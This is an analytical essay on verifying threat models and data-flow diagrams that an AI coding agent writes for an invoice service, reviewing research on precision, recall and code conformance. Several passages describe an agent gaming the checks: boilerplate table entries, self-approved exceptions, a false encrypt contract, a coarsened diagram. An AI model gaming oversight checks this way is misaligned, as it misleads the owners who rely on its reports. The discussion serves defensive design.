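Tuma and colleagues calculate precision as the number of correct threats divided by the number of correct plus incorrect ones. For the STRIDE team that is 12 / (12 + 0), or 100%. The formula leaves out the team's 15 vague entries. If all 15 were wrong, precision would be 12 out of 27, or 44%.

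Of the 15 vague entries, the other team had discussed eight, thought of a possible attack for each, and concluded that the attack was infeasible. It had skipped six more because its method excluded them. The remaining entry was a correct, high-priority threat that the other team had described properly, but nobody could have identified the threat from the STRIDE team's text.

A stricter formula would have counted the vague entries as false positives, giving the 44%. Precision figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat vague entries the same way. The choice of formula matters even more for an agent, which can produce vague entries with almost no effort. Under the lenient formula, a threat table for the invoice service with one correct cell and 45 cells of boilerplate would have a precision of 100%.

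The STRIDE team also missed a good deal. It found four high-priority threats, while the eSTRIDE team found those four and four more. The STRIDE team had 12 correct entries. The eSTRIDE team had 13, all of its entries, and six of them matched correct entries from the STRIDE team. Together the teams found 19 different correct threats, so the STRIDE team's recall was at most 63%, since both teams may have overlooked others. The study covered one system and two teams, and the percentages could easily differ elsewhere. But Tuma and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which analysts overlooked threats despite aiming for full coverage. An agent that misses a third of the threats may be no worse than a professional team working for an afternoon.

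### From a repository to a threat model

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to the firm's situation. The five researchers, all at AWS, built a tool that takes a repository and works in stages to produce threats, attack paths and recommended mitigations. They ran it on seven sample applications, including a travel booking site and a healthcare analytics system, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025.

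1. A scanner agent reads the file tree, the list of dependencies and the definitions of the cloud infrastructure. It writes a summary of the application's services, authentication and data flows.
2. A user can correct the summary, and an interviewer agent asks follow-up questions.
3. A threat agent writes the threats. Each one follows a sentence pattern with an actor, the actor's access, an action and its consequences.
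4. The user can remove false threats and point out missing ones.
5. For each threat, an agent draws an attack tree, which breaks the attacker's goal down into smaller steps.
6. A small text-comparison model matches each step with the most similar entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that attackers use.
7. Another agent writes mitigations for the matched techniques, and ordinary programs estimate probabilities and assemble the report.

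The user's corrections are optional, and the tool can also run without them.

The agents' output has to pass deterministic verifiers, which are ordinary programs that give the same answer every time. One checks that the scanner has filled in every field of its summary, and another that each threat refers only to components in that summary. Others check that each step in an attack tree has a valid parent, each mitigation refers to an existing technique, and the report contains the expected sections. When an output fails, the agent has to try again.

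Leo and colleagues acknowledge that these programs catch only structural errors and can't detect well-formed output that is wrong. The check on components also depends entirely on the scanner. If the scanner missed the file store in the invoice service, the verifier would reject a correctly identified threat to it. If the scanner wrongly reported a message queue, the verifier would accept threats to a queue that doesn't exist.

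Leo and colleagues had three language-model raters label each item "unacceptable" (0), "acceptable" (0.5), "good" (0.75) or "excellent" (1). A fourth agent could confirm or lower a score. The raters judged matches with ATT&CK only on whether they were defensible. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same tools for reading the repository and asked for everything in a single conversation, without stages or verifiers.

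| Average over the seven applications, unless noted | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches with ATT&CK techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Estimated cost per application (ThreatForest's average covers six, without the chatbot) | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single call is roughly what the firm gets if it asks its agent for a threat model, and it scored better than ThreatForest on threats and mitigations. ThreatForest produced nearly three times as many attack steps, and the size of its attack trees varied less between applications. Leo and colleagues regard this breadth as worth the extra cost. But the study doesn't show how many of the additional attack steps would work, so it is hard to say whether ThreatForest's threat models are more complete or just longer.

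The 0.29 means the raters would defend only 29% of the matches between attack steps and known techniques. In one example, the tool labelled the precondition that an insider already has access to a database as "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code. Nearly every step received a label, because the tool accepts the closest entry in the catalogue, however slight the resemblance. Readers who see an official technique number beside every step might well take it for a sign of expertise. The single call did better by letting the language model name the technique itself, although Leo and colleagues warn that the raters ran on the same family of models and could share its mistakes.

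The mitigations scored highest, which is odd because the tool derives them from matches that the raters mostly rejected. Perhaps the label matters little as long as the agent also sees the attack tree, or perhaps the raters reward concrete, actionable text whether or not it addresses the right attack. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only recommended mitigations, so they don't measure how often an agent falsely claims that a defence already exists.

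Every application also received exactly 12 threats, though a chatbot and a car factory's systems are unlikely to have the same number. The figure probably reflects the tool's instructions or the model's tendencies, so a list of 12 threats from a firm's own agent isn't evidence that the agent found them all. The chatbot had only nine attack trees for its 12 threats, although the design calls for one per threat.

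The biggest reservation is that the raters relied on the scanner's summary as their description of the application when they judged relevance and completeness. If the scanner missed a data flow, they could not notice that its threats were missing too. Leo and colleagues had a model from another family rescore a sample. Its scores were within one step of the panel's in 97.6% of cases, but they matched exactly only about half the time and were generally higher. Human experts can review the scores, but the published numbers do not depend on that review. I would therefore read 0.63 to mean that another language model found the threat models acceptable to good.

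### Comparisons with expert lists

Other researchers compare a model's threats with a list that people wrote beforehand. For *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 AWS systems, each with a threat model written by two security engineers. They tested six language models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Each model received the code that sets up each system, sometimes with a text diagram, three worked examples, or both. GPT-4.1, given both, had the highest recall on each of the five measures below.

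| What the answer had to match | Recall of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| STRIDE category | 98.7% |
| Category in OWASP's list of ten common web risks | 90.0% |
| AWS services affected | 56.0% |
| ATT&CK technique | 49.9% |
| Weakness in MITRE's CWE catalogue | 39.1% |

Recall falls sharply as the required answer becomes more specific. STRIDE has only six categories, so if the score counts matching categories, as its definition suggests, a model that mentions all six for every system gets a perfect score. So would the script that prints 46 headings for the invoice service. The score for affected services is more informative because it reflects whether the model can locate the threat in the system, and on that score even GPT-4.1 missed almost half.

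Without worked examples, the diagram raised GPT-4.1's recall for affected services from 44.7% to 51.3%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 45.6% to 53.4%. This modestly supports having the agent draw a diagram before it lists threats, but the diagrams in the experiment came from architectures that engineers had reviewed, and an agent's own diagram may be wrong.

Munshi and colleagues publish no count of false positives, so a model could raise its recall by listing more threats. They also measured how similar the generated text was to the engineers' text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually scored highest on similarity of meaning but trailed GPT-4.1 by about ten percentage points or more on STRIDE categories. Similarity scores are a poor test of truth because "The API checks the signature" and "The API does not check the signature" are very similar sentences, although they contradict each other.

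*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) also used automatic text comparison, but its human baselines are more useful to the firm because they include both novices and experts. The study compared 56 threat models from six tools with four human baselines for two applications that involve biometric authentication. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts found. The wording of the prompts mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying model. If that still holds, the firm may gain as much from a better-worded requirement as from a more expensive model.

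A third comparison, *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, tests OpenAI's o1 and o3 and a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, alone or as a pair of agents, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models quickly produced plausible threats, including some not among the 745, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

More favourable results tend to come from easier tests. Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats from a tool called AegisShield with 243 expert threats from 15 case studies and found them similar in meaning. He also reports that the tool reduced complexity, as measured by readability scores, and mapped 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques. However, a high mapping rate doesn't establish that the mappings are right, since ThreatForest mapped nearly all of its attack steps and its raters rejected 71% of the results.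 In *Auspex* (2025), eight experts each reviewed a generated threat model and mostly agreed that the threats were clear and realistic, though a threat model can meet both criteria and still omit the most important threat.

### Newer models

All of these comparisons use models that are at least a year old, and the 2026 literature does little to update them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight fairly small open models in 52 configurations. Each model had to assign STRIDE categories to six known threats against 5G mobile networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts didn't reliably help. The researchers concluded that none of this was enough for reliable threat modeling.

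Their result is weak evidence about current coding agents, because the models tested were much smaller and only had to categorize threats they were given. Finding a threat is harder, and its category often doesn't matter. The failures are still instructive. Some answers contained categories that don't exist in STRIDE, and others had a label that contradicted the explanation beside it. A script can catch an invalid category, but someone has to read the entry to notice a contradiction.

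*Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that several agents in a simulated team discussion can identify privacy threats more accurately and comprehensively. This seems to conflict with ThreatForest, where a single call did at least as well as many stages. But both results may be right, because the agents in ThreatForest each handle a different stage and don't discuss each other's threats.

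Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* offers an anecdote about the newest large models. It criticises a threat model that a chatbot wrote for a small web application. The post attributes the threat model to Claude, but it comes from a magazine article about OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so it isn't clear which language model wrote it. The threat model correctly identified several coding errors, including SQL injection and a password in the source code. But its list of "assets at risk" mixed things an attacker might want, such as the user database, with methods of attack and their effects.

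Shostack calls the result a bad threat model that is just credible enough to convince a non-expert. He objects partly to the method, because he thinks threat modeling should begin with the four questions and not with assets, though he also sells training in that approach. His more persuasive point is that a muddled list makes it hard to see what is missing. If the list contained only assets, a reader could check it against the application to find any that were left out. We can't tell from one example how often newer models do this, and a single prompt from a magazine is hardly a fair test of what they can do with a detailed requirement.

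### Typical errors

Generic entries are the easiest errors to recognise. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw, suggest mitigations, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system. The invoice service's boilerplate cell about data in transit does none of this. Human analysts also write generic entries, such as the 15 vague threats in the automotive study, but fatigue usually limits how many they produce.

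Invented components are a bigger problem. In ThreatForest, references to technology absent from the scanner's summary were among the most common defects in the threats, even though a verifier was supposed to reject threats with unknown components. Presumably the verifier checks the list of components attached to each threat and ignores the prose. Leo and colleagues did not separately measure how often the tool invents things. The firm's requirement to list the files for each element helps, because an invented message queue has no files. An invented property of a real component, such as a false claim that the database encrypts its backups, is harder to catch because the database exists and the claim looks normal.

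The third common error is missing threats specific to the system. Suppose the firm let regular customers pay in instalments. A customer might pay the first instalment and find the whole invoice marked as paid. This threat depends on an arrangement between the firm and its customers, so an agent can't derive it from STRIDE or general knowledge of payment services. The poor results on expert-level threats in Mollaeefar and colleagues' benchmark are consistent with this weakness, although the benchmark doesn't establish the cause.

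A reader can strike out a generic entry in seconds and check an invented component against the repository, but a missing threat leaves nothing to check. Asking the agent for a longer list may turn up a few missing threats, but it will also produce more generic entries and invented components. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) suggests that novices who consult a language model about which threats are real may accept more false ones.

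### When the expert's list is incomplete

Studies that compare a model's threats with an expert's list usually count any threat outside the list as a false positive, even if it is real. In the automotive study, the eSTRIDE team found 13 correct threats and the STRIDE team found 12, but only six were common to both. If a researcher used the eSTRIDE team's correct threats as the answer key, the STRIDE team's 12 would score 50% precision and 46% recall, even though professionals found them and all 12 were correct.

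Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because the eSTRIDE team used a method that leaves out less important threats. Even so, a language model with the same scores against the same key might be about as good as the STRIDE team, or it might have invented half of its entries. The two percentages would be the same in either case, so someone has to examine the six entries that don't match.

Researchers who have looked at the extra entries found that some had merit. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports plausible threats outside its list of 745. *Beyond Words* (2024) compared language models of that period with human experts at risk analysis and found the humans more accurate overall. But the human experts never added a valid risk to the reference answers, while general-purpose models did so in about 18% of the scenarios, and in about 52% when they could look up relevant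 documents. The study concludes that language models can discover risks that humans couldn't, though experts with more time might have found them.

The scores also depend on how specific the reference list is. Munshi and colleagues say their engineers' threat models name only high-level threats, partly so that attackers can't use them as instructions. A language model that describes a precise attack on one storage bucket may match such a list less well than one that answers in general terms, even though the precise answer would be more useful to the people who run the system.

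Leo and colleagues used language-model raters instead of an expert's list, which avoids penalising a threat just because an expert forgot it. But the raters may rate a false threat as plausible for the same reasons that the first model wrote it, and they are unlikely to flag a missing threat that they would not have generated themselves.

An incomplete reference list affects precision and recall differently. If every threat on the list is real, each one the agent omits is a miss, so recall is accurate for the listed threats. It doesn't cover unlisted threats, whose number researchers can at best estimate. Precision is less reliable, because a real threat that the agent reports but the list lacks is counted as an error until someone confirms it. So if the firm hires a specialist for a day and compares the specialist's list with the agent's, it should add whatever the agent missed, but it shouldn't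 delete what the specialist didn't mention until someone has tried the attack or read the code that is supposed to prevent it.

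## Checking the data-flow diagram against the code

The data-flow diagram is easier to check than the threat list because it describes something that exists. Every data flow in the running invoice service comes from a line of code, a setting or a library, and someone can look for it there. Nobody has a complete list of the service's real threats, so the firm can't check the agent's list against one.

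The check compares the declared diagram with an extracted diagram, which a person or program derives from the code, configuration or running system without using the declared one. Any difference between the two means there is an error in the declared diagram, the code or the extraction.

### Reflexion models

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) observes that engineers reason about software with box-and-arrow sketches, which are almost always inaccurate. A program can generate an accurate diagram from the code, but it may look quite different from the one the engineers have in mind. The paper's solution is to keep the engineers' sketch and compute where it agrees with the code. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) divides the work into five steps, which apply to a threat model as follows.

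1. Choose the high-level model, which here is the declared diagram.
2. Extract a list of interactions from the system, such as which function calls which.
3. Write a map that assigns parts of the code to elements of the diagram.
4. Have a program replace each part of the code with its element. This turns the list of interactions into arrows, which the program compares with the declared ones.
5. Investigate the differences, correct the inputs if necessary, and repeat.

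D is the set of declared flows, and E is the set of extracted flows after mapping. Every flow is in both sets, only in D, or only in E.

| Result | Set | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | D ∩ E | The flow is in the diagram and in the code |
| Divergence | E \ D | The flow is only in the code |
| Absence | D \ E | The flow is only in the diagram |

In the paper's main example, a developer who knew Unix memory management sketched how he expected it to work in NetBSD, a version of Unix he had not studied. The extraction produced more than 15,000 calls between functions. A seven-line map was enough to sort the ones he cared about, because a single line could assign every file with "pager" in its name to the same box. The comparison showed unexpected calls from the file system to the pager. He read them and concluded that the file system had optimisations that relied on information from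 the pager. So a divergence can have a harmless explanation, but someone has to read the code to find it.

Absences are harder to interpret. The declared flow may not exist, or it may exist in code that the map doesn't cover, and Murphy and colleagues leave it to the engineer to decide which. One wrongly drawn arrow can also produce both an absence and a divergence. Suppose the invoice service's API gave the browser a temporary link, and the file store then sent the PDF directly to the browser. The declared flow from the file store to the API would be an absence, and the real flow from the file store to the browser would be a divergence that crosses the trust boundary.

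The amount of work varies widely. A Microsoft engineer used the method on Excel, which had more than a million lines of code. After four weeks, he had a map of over 1,600 entries and many differences he had never looked into, mostly in parts that didn't matter for his task. A company that compared a 6,000-line subsystem with its design documents found no differences. The invoice service is probably closer to the second case.

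### The logo fetch

This comparison exposes a fault in the PDF worker. A business customer can enter the web address of its logo, and the worker fetches the logo and prints it on the customer's invoices. The agent left this fetch out of the diagram but wrote the following code for it.

```python
# pdf/render.py
reply = requests.get(customer["logo_url"], timeout=5)
page.draw_image(reply.content)
```

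The diagram includes the flows that carry the address from the browser to the API and from the API to the worker. It omits only the last flow, from the worker to a third-party server.

The method of Murphy and colleagues might not reveal this. Their program draws an arrow only if the map covers both ends of an interaction. Here, the map assigns `pdf/render.py` to the PDF worker but doesn't assign the general library for web requests at the other end to anything, so the program would drop the call. An engineer could still find the call with a separate query for unmapped code, but would have to think to run one. The problem is worse for the firm because it requires the agent to name the files for each element and flow, so the agent in effect writes the map. An agent that forgot the logo server in the diagram is unlikely to have listed a file for it.

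In *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006) adapted reflexion models to Microsoft's threat models, two years before Shostack listed comparing threat models with code as an open problem. Their tool has a reusable catalogue of rules for security-relevant functions, such as those that access files, the network or the Windows registry (a database of settings). If a program calls one of these functions and the declared diagram has no matching element, the tool adds the element and marks it as a divergence.

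They demonstrated the tool on Minesweeper, the small game that came with Windows. Its declared diagram lacked two entry points, the registry and the Game Explorer. Omitting the Game Explorer was serious because it enforces parental controls. They also tried the tool on an implementation of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. The old threat model referred to program files that no longer existed, but the tool produced a usable diagram within minutes. One unexpected arrow in the diagram led to a function whose documentation advised against using it because of security loopholes, and the developers agreed to act.

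A catalogue for the invoice service could be short.

| If the code does this | The script adds this to the extracted diagram |
|---|---|
| Registers an address at which it accepts requests | A flow from an external entity |
| Sends a web request | An external entity, a flow to it and a flow back |
| Opens a database connection | A data store |
| Reads or writes files outside its own folder | A data store |
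| Starts another program | A process |

The second rule matches the call in `pdf/render.py`, and the comparison then comes out as follows.

| Extracted flow | Declared? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser to web API, and back | Yes | 2 convergences |
| Payment provider to web API | Yes | 1 convergence |
| Web API to database, and back | Yes | 2 convergences |
| Web API to PDF worker | Yes | 1 convergence |
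| PDF worker to file store | Yes | 1 convergence |
| File store to web API | Yes | 1 convergence |
| PDF worker to the server at `logo_url` | No | 1 divergence |
| The server at `logo_url` to PDF worker | No | 1 divergence |

There are eight convergences, two divergences and no absences. The reviewer now has one line of code to look at and should ask who decides where the request goes, which in this case is the customer.

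That makes the service vulnerable to server-side request forgery, an attack in which someone gets a server to send a request to an address they choose. The server can often reach machines that outsiders can't. For example, many cloud machines can request credentials for the hosting account from a fixed internal address. If a customer enters that address as a logo's location, the PDF worker sends the request from inside the network. The attacker may not get the credentials, because the reply won't be an image and so may never appear in a PDF, and some hosting companies require an extra header that this code doesn't send. But an attacker can still learn from error messages and delays which internal machines exist, and some internal systems carry out an action as soon as a request arrives.

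Correcting the diagram also adds cells to the threat table.

| | Elements | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Declared diagram | 14 | 46 |
| Logo server, an external entity (S, R) | 1 | 2 |
| Request from the PDF worker (T, I, D) | 1 | 3 |
| Reply to the PDF worker (T, I, D) | 1 | 3 |
| Corrected diagram | 17 | 54 |

The external entity adds two cells and the two flows add six, bringing the total from 46 to 54. Both flows cross the trust boundary. The declared table already had an information disclosure cell for the PDF worker, so an analyst could have found the forgery threat without the correction. But the declared diagram showed no contact between the worker and anything outside, so the analyst had no particular reason to think of it.

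The firm can accept the fetch, add it to the diagram and have the agent fill in the eight cells. Or it can have the agent change the feature so that customers upload their logo through the API, which removes the outgoing request. For a harmless divergence, such as a check for software updates, it can record an exception. The tool by Abi-Antoun and colleagues stores a reason with each exception, along with the function calls it covers, and flags the exception as suspicious if those calls later change. The owner should approve each exception, because an agent allowed to approve its own exceptions can clear the whole list by writing "expected behaviour" beside every entry.

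### Checking what a process does with data

A convergence establishes only that data moves between two elements. The flow from the payment provider converges whether or not the API checks the signature on a payment notice. Testing individual defences is a separate job, but one group has extended the diagram comparison part of the way in that direction. Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues (2022), in *Checking security compliance between models and code*, compare data-flow diagrams with Java programs, including some of what happens inside each process. (Tuma was also the first author of the study of the two automotive teams.)

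Their diagrams contain more information than the invoice service's. The designer labels each piece of data as high or low confidentiality and can give a process one or more "security contracts", which determine how the label changes as data passes through the process.

| Contract | What the process does | Label on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | Encrypts or hashes the data | Low |
| Decrypt | Decrypts the data | High if the input is high, otherwise low |
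| Join | Combines several inputs | The most restrictive label among the inputs |
| Forward | Passes the data on or copies it | The same as the input |

The designer also marks "attacker zones", the parts of the diagram where an attacker could read everything. A program then follows each piece of data from its source through the diagram, changes its label according to the contracts, and reports a leak if anything with a high label reaches an attacker zone. This process, called label propagation, works before any code exists.

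In the invoice service, the PDF worker joins confidential invoice data with a non-confidential logo, so the finished PDF gets a high label. If the firm treated the file store as an attacker zone, the program would report a leak. The agent could remove that report by adding one line to the diagram that gives the worker an encrypt contract. Someone would then have to check whether the worker's code encrypts anything.

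The tool first has to match the code to the processes in the diagram. It starts by splitting names, such as `Get_Passwords` in the diagram and `getPassword` in the code, into words. It suggests a match if enough of the words agree, allowing for small differences in spelling. It then checks whether the method handles the right types of data and whether the methods call each other as the diagram's flows require. The user accepts or rejects the suggestions, adds at least one match by hand, and starts the next round.

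Tuma and colleagues consider it infeasible to create a fully automatic mapping that is both correct and complete, because developers can implement the same diagram in many ways depending on the architecture and programming language. Their results support this. Across five open-source Java projects, the tool's first-round suggestions had an average precision of 50.5% and recall of 69.8%, so about half of them were wrong. By the last round (the second to fifth, depending on the project), precision had risen to 87.2% and recall to 92%. But two of the researchers guided the tool, and they had also drawn the diagrams and written the correct answers. A reviewer who doesn't know the code would probably do worse.

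With the mapping in place, the tool runs two compliance checks. For encrypt and decrypt contracts, it looks for a call to a known cryptographic function in the process's methods. For forward and join contracts, it traces the paths data takes into and out of those methods and tries to match each path to a contract. It classifies an unmatched contract as an absence and an unmatched path as a divergence.

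The researchers tested the checks on two of the projects: the password store of the Eclipse programming environment and iTrust, a web application for hospitals. They extended the diagrams with contracts that the code did not fulfil and counted how many of these the tool reported.

| | Encrypt and decrypt | Forward and join |
|---|---|---|
| Added contracts | 200 | 232 |
| Correctly reported | 189 | 152 |
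| Missed | 11 | 80 |
| False alarms | 0 | 39 |
| Average precision | 100% | 79.6% |
| Average recall | 94.5% | 65.5% |

All 11 missed encrypt and decrypt contracts were in iTrust, which uses one function for both operations and selects between them with a parameter. The forward and join check was much less consistent. For one Eclipse diagram it found only one of 15 violations, partly because most of the data there is plain text strings, which the tool can't easily tell apart.

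These figures are encouraging for a firm that wants to catch an agent claiming encryption that doesn't exist. But the encryption check is shallow, because a process passes if it contains a single cryptographic call anywhere. A PDF worker that encrypted its log file but stored the invoices unencrypted would pass. The experiment also tested only for cases where the diagram contains something that the code lacks. The logo fetch is the opposite case, so the recall of 65.5% doesn't show how often the tool would catch it.

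Tuma and colleagues also used the diagrams to reduce false alarms from FlowDroid, a program that reports when sensitive data can reach a place where it might leave the system. FlowDroid's standard settings don't reflect which of a project's data is sensitive or where that data is allowed to go, but the diagram contains both. Adding this information reduced false alarms by 62% for Eclipse and 30% for iTrust. The researchers believed that neither project had any real leaks, so they counted every alarm as false. The experiment therefore can't show whether the new settings would also hide real leaks.

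That matters if an agent wrote the diagram, because once the agent declares that invoice data may flow to the file store, the program stops reporting that flow, whether or not the owner would have allowed it. FlowDroid would also be of little use against the logo fetch in this setup, because it tracks confidential data as it leaves. The danger in the logo fetch is that an outsider controls the logo address, which isn't confidential.

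### Extracting a diagram automatically

*Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* (Schneider and Scandariato, 2023) reports the largest published test of extracting data-flow diagrams from code. Microservices are small programs that together make up one application, like the web API and PDF worker in the invoice service. The paper's tool, Code2DFD, searches code as text for keywords that are treated as evidence. For example, the Java marker `@FeignClient(name = "account-service")` is evidence of a flow between the service that contains it and the account service.

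The tool needs an extra step to trace names that developers choose themselves. If it finds the name of a known password-hashing component, it notes what the developer called it, such as `encoder`, and then searches for places where the code uses that name. It records the file and line behind every element, flow and security feature, so a reviewer who doubts an arrow can check the code behind it.

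Schneider and Scandariato compared their tool's output with diagrams a researcher had drawn by hand. The figures below are for the ten applications they had not examined while developing the tool.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Services, including databases | 99% | 100% |
| External entities | 90% | 90% |
| Data flows | 96% | 84% |
| Security features | 88% | 75% |
| Everything | 93% | 85% |

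The tool finds the diagram's boxes more easily than its arrows, which represent data flows, because an application's build files usually list its services, while the evidence for one flow may be spread over several files. The tool missed 29 of the 181 data flows in the ten applications. If an agent leaves a flow out of the declared diagram and the tool misses it too, the comparison won't flag the omission. At this recall, about one omission in six would go undetected if the agent's and the tool's mistakes were unrelated. The true share could well be higher, because an obscure flow is easy for both the agent and the tool to miss.

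The tool takes four seconds on average, so a firm could run it after every commit. However, it works only for Java applications that use the Spring framework, and it has 43 modules for particular technologies. Schneider and Scandariato expect that adapting it to Python would take limited effort, but the firm can't use it on the invoice service until someone does that. The tool also recognises security functions only if they come from known libraries. The test applications were small to medium-sized because the researchers left out any that were too large to draw by hand. They also left out any with a technology that no other application used.

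Infrastructure definitions are a simpler source. These text files specify which programs, databases and storage a hosting system should start. *A set of semantic data flow diagrams and its security analysis* (Brazhuk, 2023) presents 180 diagrams generated from such files in the Docker Compose format. Each container becomes a process, each storage volume a data store, and each open port a flow from a remote user. The method has no rule for outgoing traffic, so a container that fetches logos from the internet looks the same in the diagram as one that doesn't.

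Schneider and Scandariato measured how much such files leave out by running another tool, which relies mostly on Docker Compose files, on the ten of their applications that it could read. The tool had 99% precision but only 58% recall, and it found just 13% of the external entities. For the invoice service, checking the infrastructure files would probably confirm that the database exists but could easily miss the logo server.

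The firm can also extract flows from the running service, which Murphy and colleagues mention as a possibility. Tuma and colleagues describe a later approach by Jasser, which records a system's behaviour and checks it against security rules after a person has mapped the code by hand. Unlike a search of the code, a recording contains the actual destination of each request, but it covers only what happened while it was being made. If none of the test customers has a logo, the PDF worker never fetches one, so whoever runs the test should fill in every optional field.

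A variant that takes little work is to enforce the declared diagram with network rules. In the agent's diagram, the PDF worker receives data from the API and writes to the file store. If the firm blocks all the worker's other connections, the first customer who enters a logo address will get an invoice without a logo, and the log will show what the worker tried to reach. The customer may complain, but the firm will have learned about the undeclared flow, and the attack will fail in the meantime.

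### Language models as extractors

A language model could avoid the dependence on one language and framework, since it can read Python as easily as Java and doesn't need a separate module for each library. But the published work from 2026 mostly addresses related problems. The review *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes studies that use language models to recover class diagrams from Java code. A class diagram shows how a program is organised, so even an accurate one could omit the logo fetch.

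*xDECAF* (2026) presents an open tool that checks data-flow diagrams against security rules, and reports on current research on using language models to draft such diagrams from written requirements. These drafts could save a designer time, but they would only give the firm a second declared diagram. If the requirements leave out the worker's logo downloads, the draft will too. ThreatForest's scanner agent comes closer to a check against the code because it summarises data flows from a repository, but the published scores are based on the assumption that its summary is correct.

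Until someone measures how many flows a language model finds in code, the firm can have a language model and a script check each other. The language model has to give a file and line for every flow it reports, and the script rejects any flow whose line doesn't exist or contains no relevant call. This catches many invented flows. The script also searches the code for everything in the catalogue, and the language model has to assign each match to a flow. It then has to account for `requests.get`, even if it missed the call when it first read the code.

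### Where the comparison fails

Some behaviour isn't visible in the code. Abi-Antoun and colleagues found a Windows component that saved its settings by starting a second program, which then wrote them to the registry. Their tool detected that the component started something but not what, so they had to read the source to find out. The invoice service keeps the logo's address in the database, so searching the code shows that the service makes a request but not where the request goes. The extracted diagram has one box called "logo server", but the request could go to any machine the PDF worker can reach, including the database inside the trust boundary.

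Third-party code can also hide web requests. Many PDF libraries accept a web page as input and download its images themselves. If the agent had inserted the logo's address into such a page and passed it to the library, `pdf/render.py` would contain no web request, and the catalogue would miss the fetch. A recording or a blocked connection would still reveal it. None of these methods can check what happens inside the payment provider's systems, so that has to remain an assumption.

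The results also depend on how much detail the diagram has. When Abi-Antoun and colleagues first compared a detailed diagram of one large Windows component with its code, they got 11 convergences, 44 divergences and 30 absences. Most of the mismatches came from the way they had grouped the functions without asking the developers. The developer had also drawn three processes, following the layers of the code, where one was enough. After an hour's meeting, some emails and minor corrections, the researchers could account for every difference.

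The invoice service's clean result also depends on a drawing convention. Its diagram omits the API's acknowledgement of a payment notice because the acknowledgement carries no business data. An extractor that drew a return arrow for every exchange would report this omission as a divergence. The number of divergences therefore varies with the drawing convention, which makes it a poor measure of an agent's work.

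An agent can also exploit the diagram's level of detail. If it draws the whole service as one process and everything outside as one entity called "internet", with arrows both ways, the logo fetch counts as a convergence, and the diagram is accurate but almost useless. The owner can prevent this by approving the level of detail along with the short model before coding starts, and by requiring a separate box for every outside party.

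The comparison also doesn't show whether the trust boundaries are in the right place. Tuma and colleagues leave boundaries out of their method, although they consider them useful for analysing threats. Abi-Antoun and colleagues copy them from the declared diagram into the extracted one because their tool can't infer them. A misplaced boundary would therefore appear in both diagrams, and the firm still has to judge whether the PDF worker needs its own boundary.

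The most serious limitation for the firm is that the same language model may produce both diagrams. It may then leave the logo download out of both, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The firm can reduce this risk by using a different company's model or a catalogue that the coding agent neither wrote nor can edit. A log of the PDF worker's outgoing connections is better still, provided the agent has no permission to change the logging, because the log doesn't depend on what a language model includes in a diagram.

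## Judging whether the list of threats is complete

Once the diagram matches the code, the firm knows where threats could arise, but not whether the agent has listed them all. An agent that calls its threat model complete could be making any of four claims, some much easier to check than others.

### Four kinds of completeness

| Complete relative to | Meaning | What a script can check | What a person has to judge |
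|---|---|---|---|
| The threat table | Every cell has an entry | All of it | Nothing |
| The declared diagram | The list includes every threat that an analyst could derive from the diagram | Whether every element and flow has its cells | Whether a cell needs several threats, and whether any threat arises from several elements together |
| A catalogue of known attacks | For each attack in the catalogue, the model lists a threat or explains why the attack doesn't apply | Whether every attack has an answer | Whether the answers are right |
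| The real system | The list includes every threat that matters | Fragments only | Everything else, with no point at which the work is finished |

A full table is the weakest kind of completeness. A script can quickly confirm that all 46 cells of the agent's table contain text, but one cell can hold several threats. The cell for spoofing the payment provider covers a customer who forges a payment notice. A former employee who still has the signing secret could also forge one, and the signature check would not stop it. A list that leaves out the former employee still fills the table, but it is incomplete relative to the diagram.

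An agent can make both of those claims easier to satisfy by drawing fewer elements in its diagram. It can't shrink a catalogue that somebody else wrote, so a catalogue can reveal what the diagram lacks. If the agent had been required to consider server-side request forgery, it would have had to state which code sends requests to addresses that outsiders supply, and it might have noticed that the diagram omitted the logo fetch.

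A reviewer can find threats missing from the list but can never establish that the list is complete. The threats to the real system include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and what counts as a threat also depends on facts outside the code and on what the owner would regard as harm.

### Forty-six filled cells

An agent doesn't need to understand the invoice service to fill the table. This short program would do it.

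```python
sentences = {
    "S": "An attacker could impersonate the {}.",
    "T": "An attacker could tamper with the {}.",
    "R": "The {} could deny an action.",
    "I": "An attacker could read confidential data from the {}.",
    "D": "An attacker could make the {} unavailable.",
    "E": "An attacker could gain privileges through the {}.",
}
for element, categories in diagram:
    for category in categories:
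        print(sentences[category].format(element))
```

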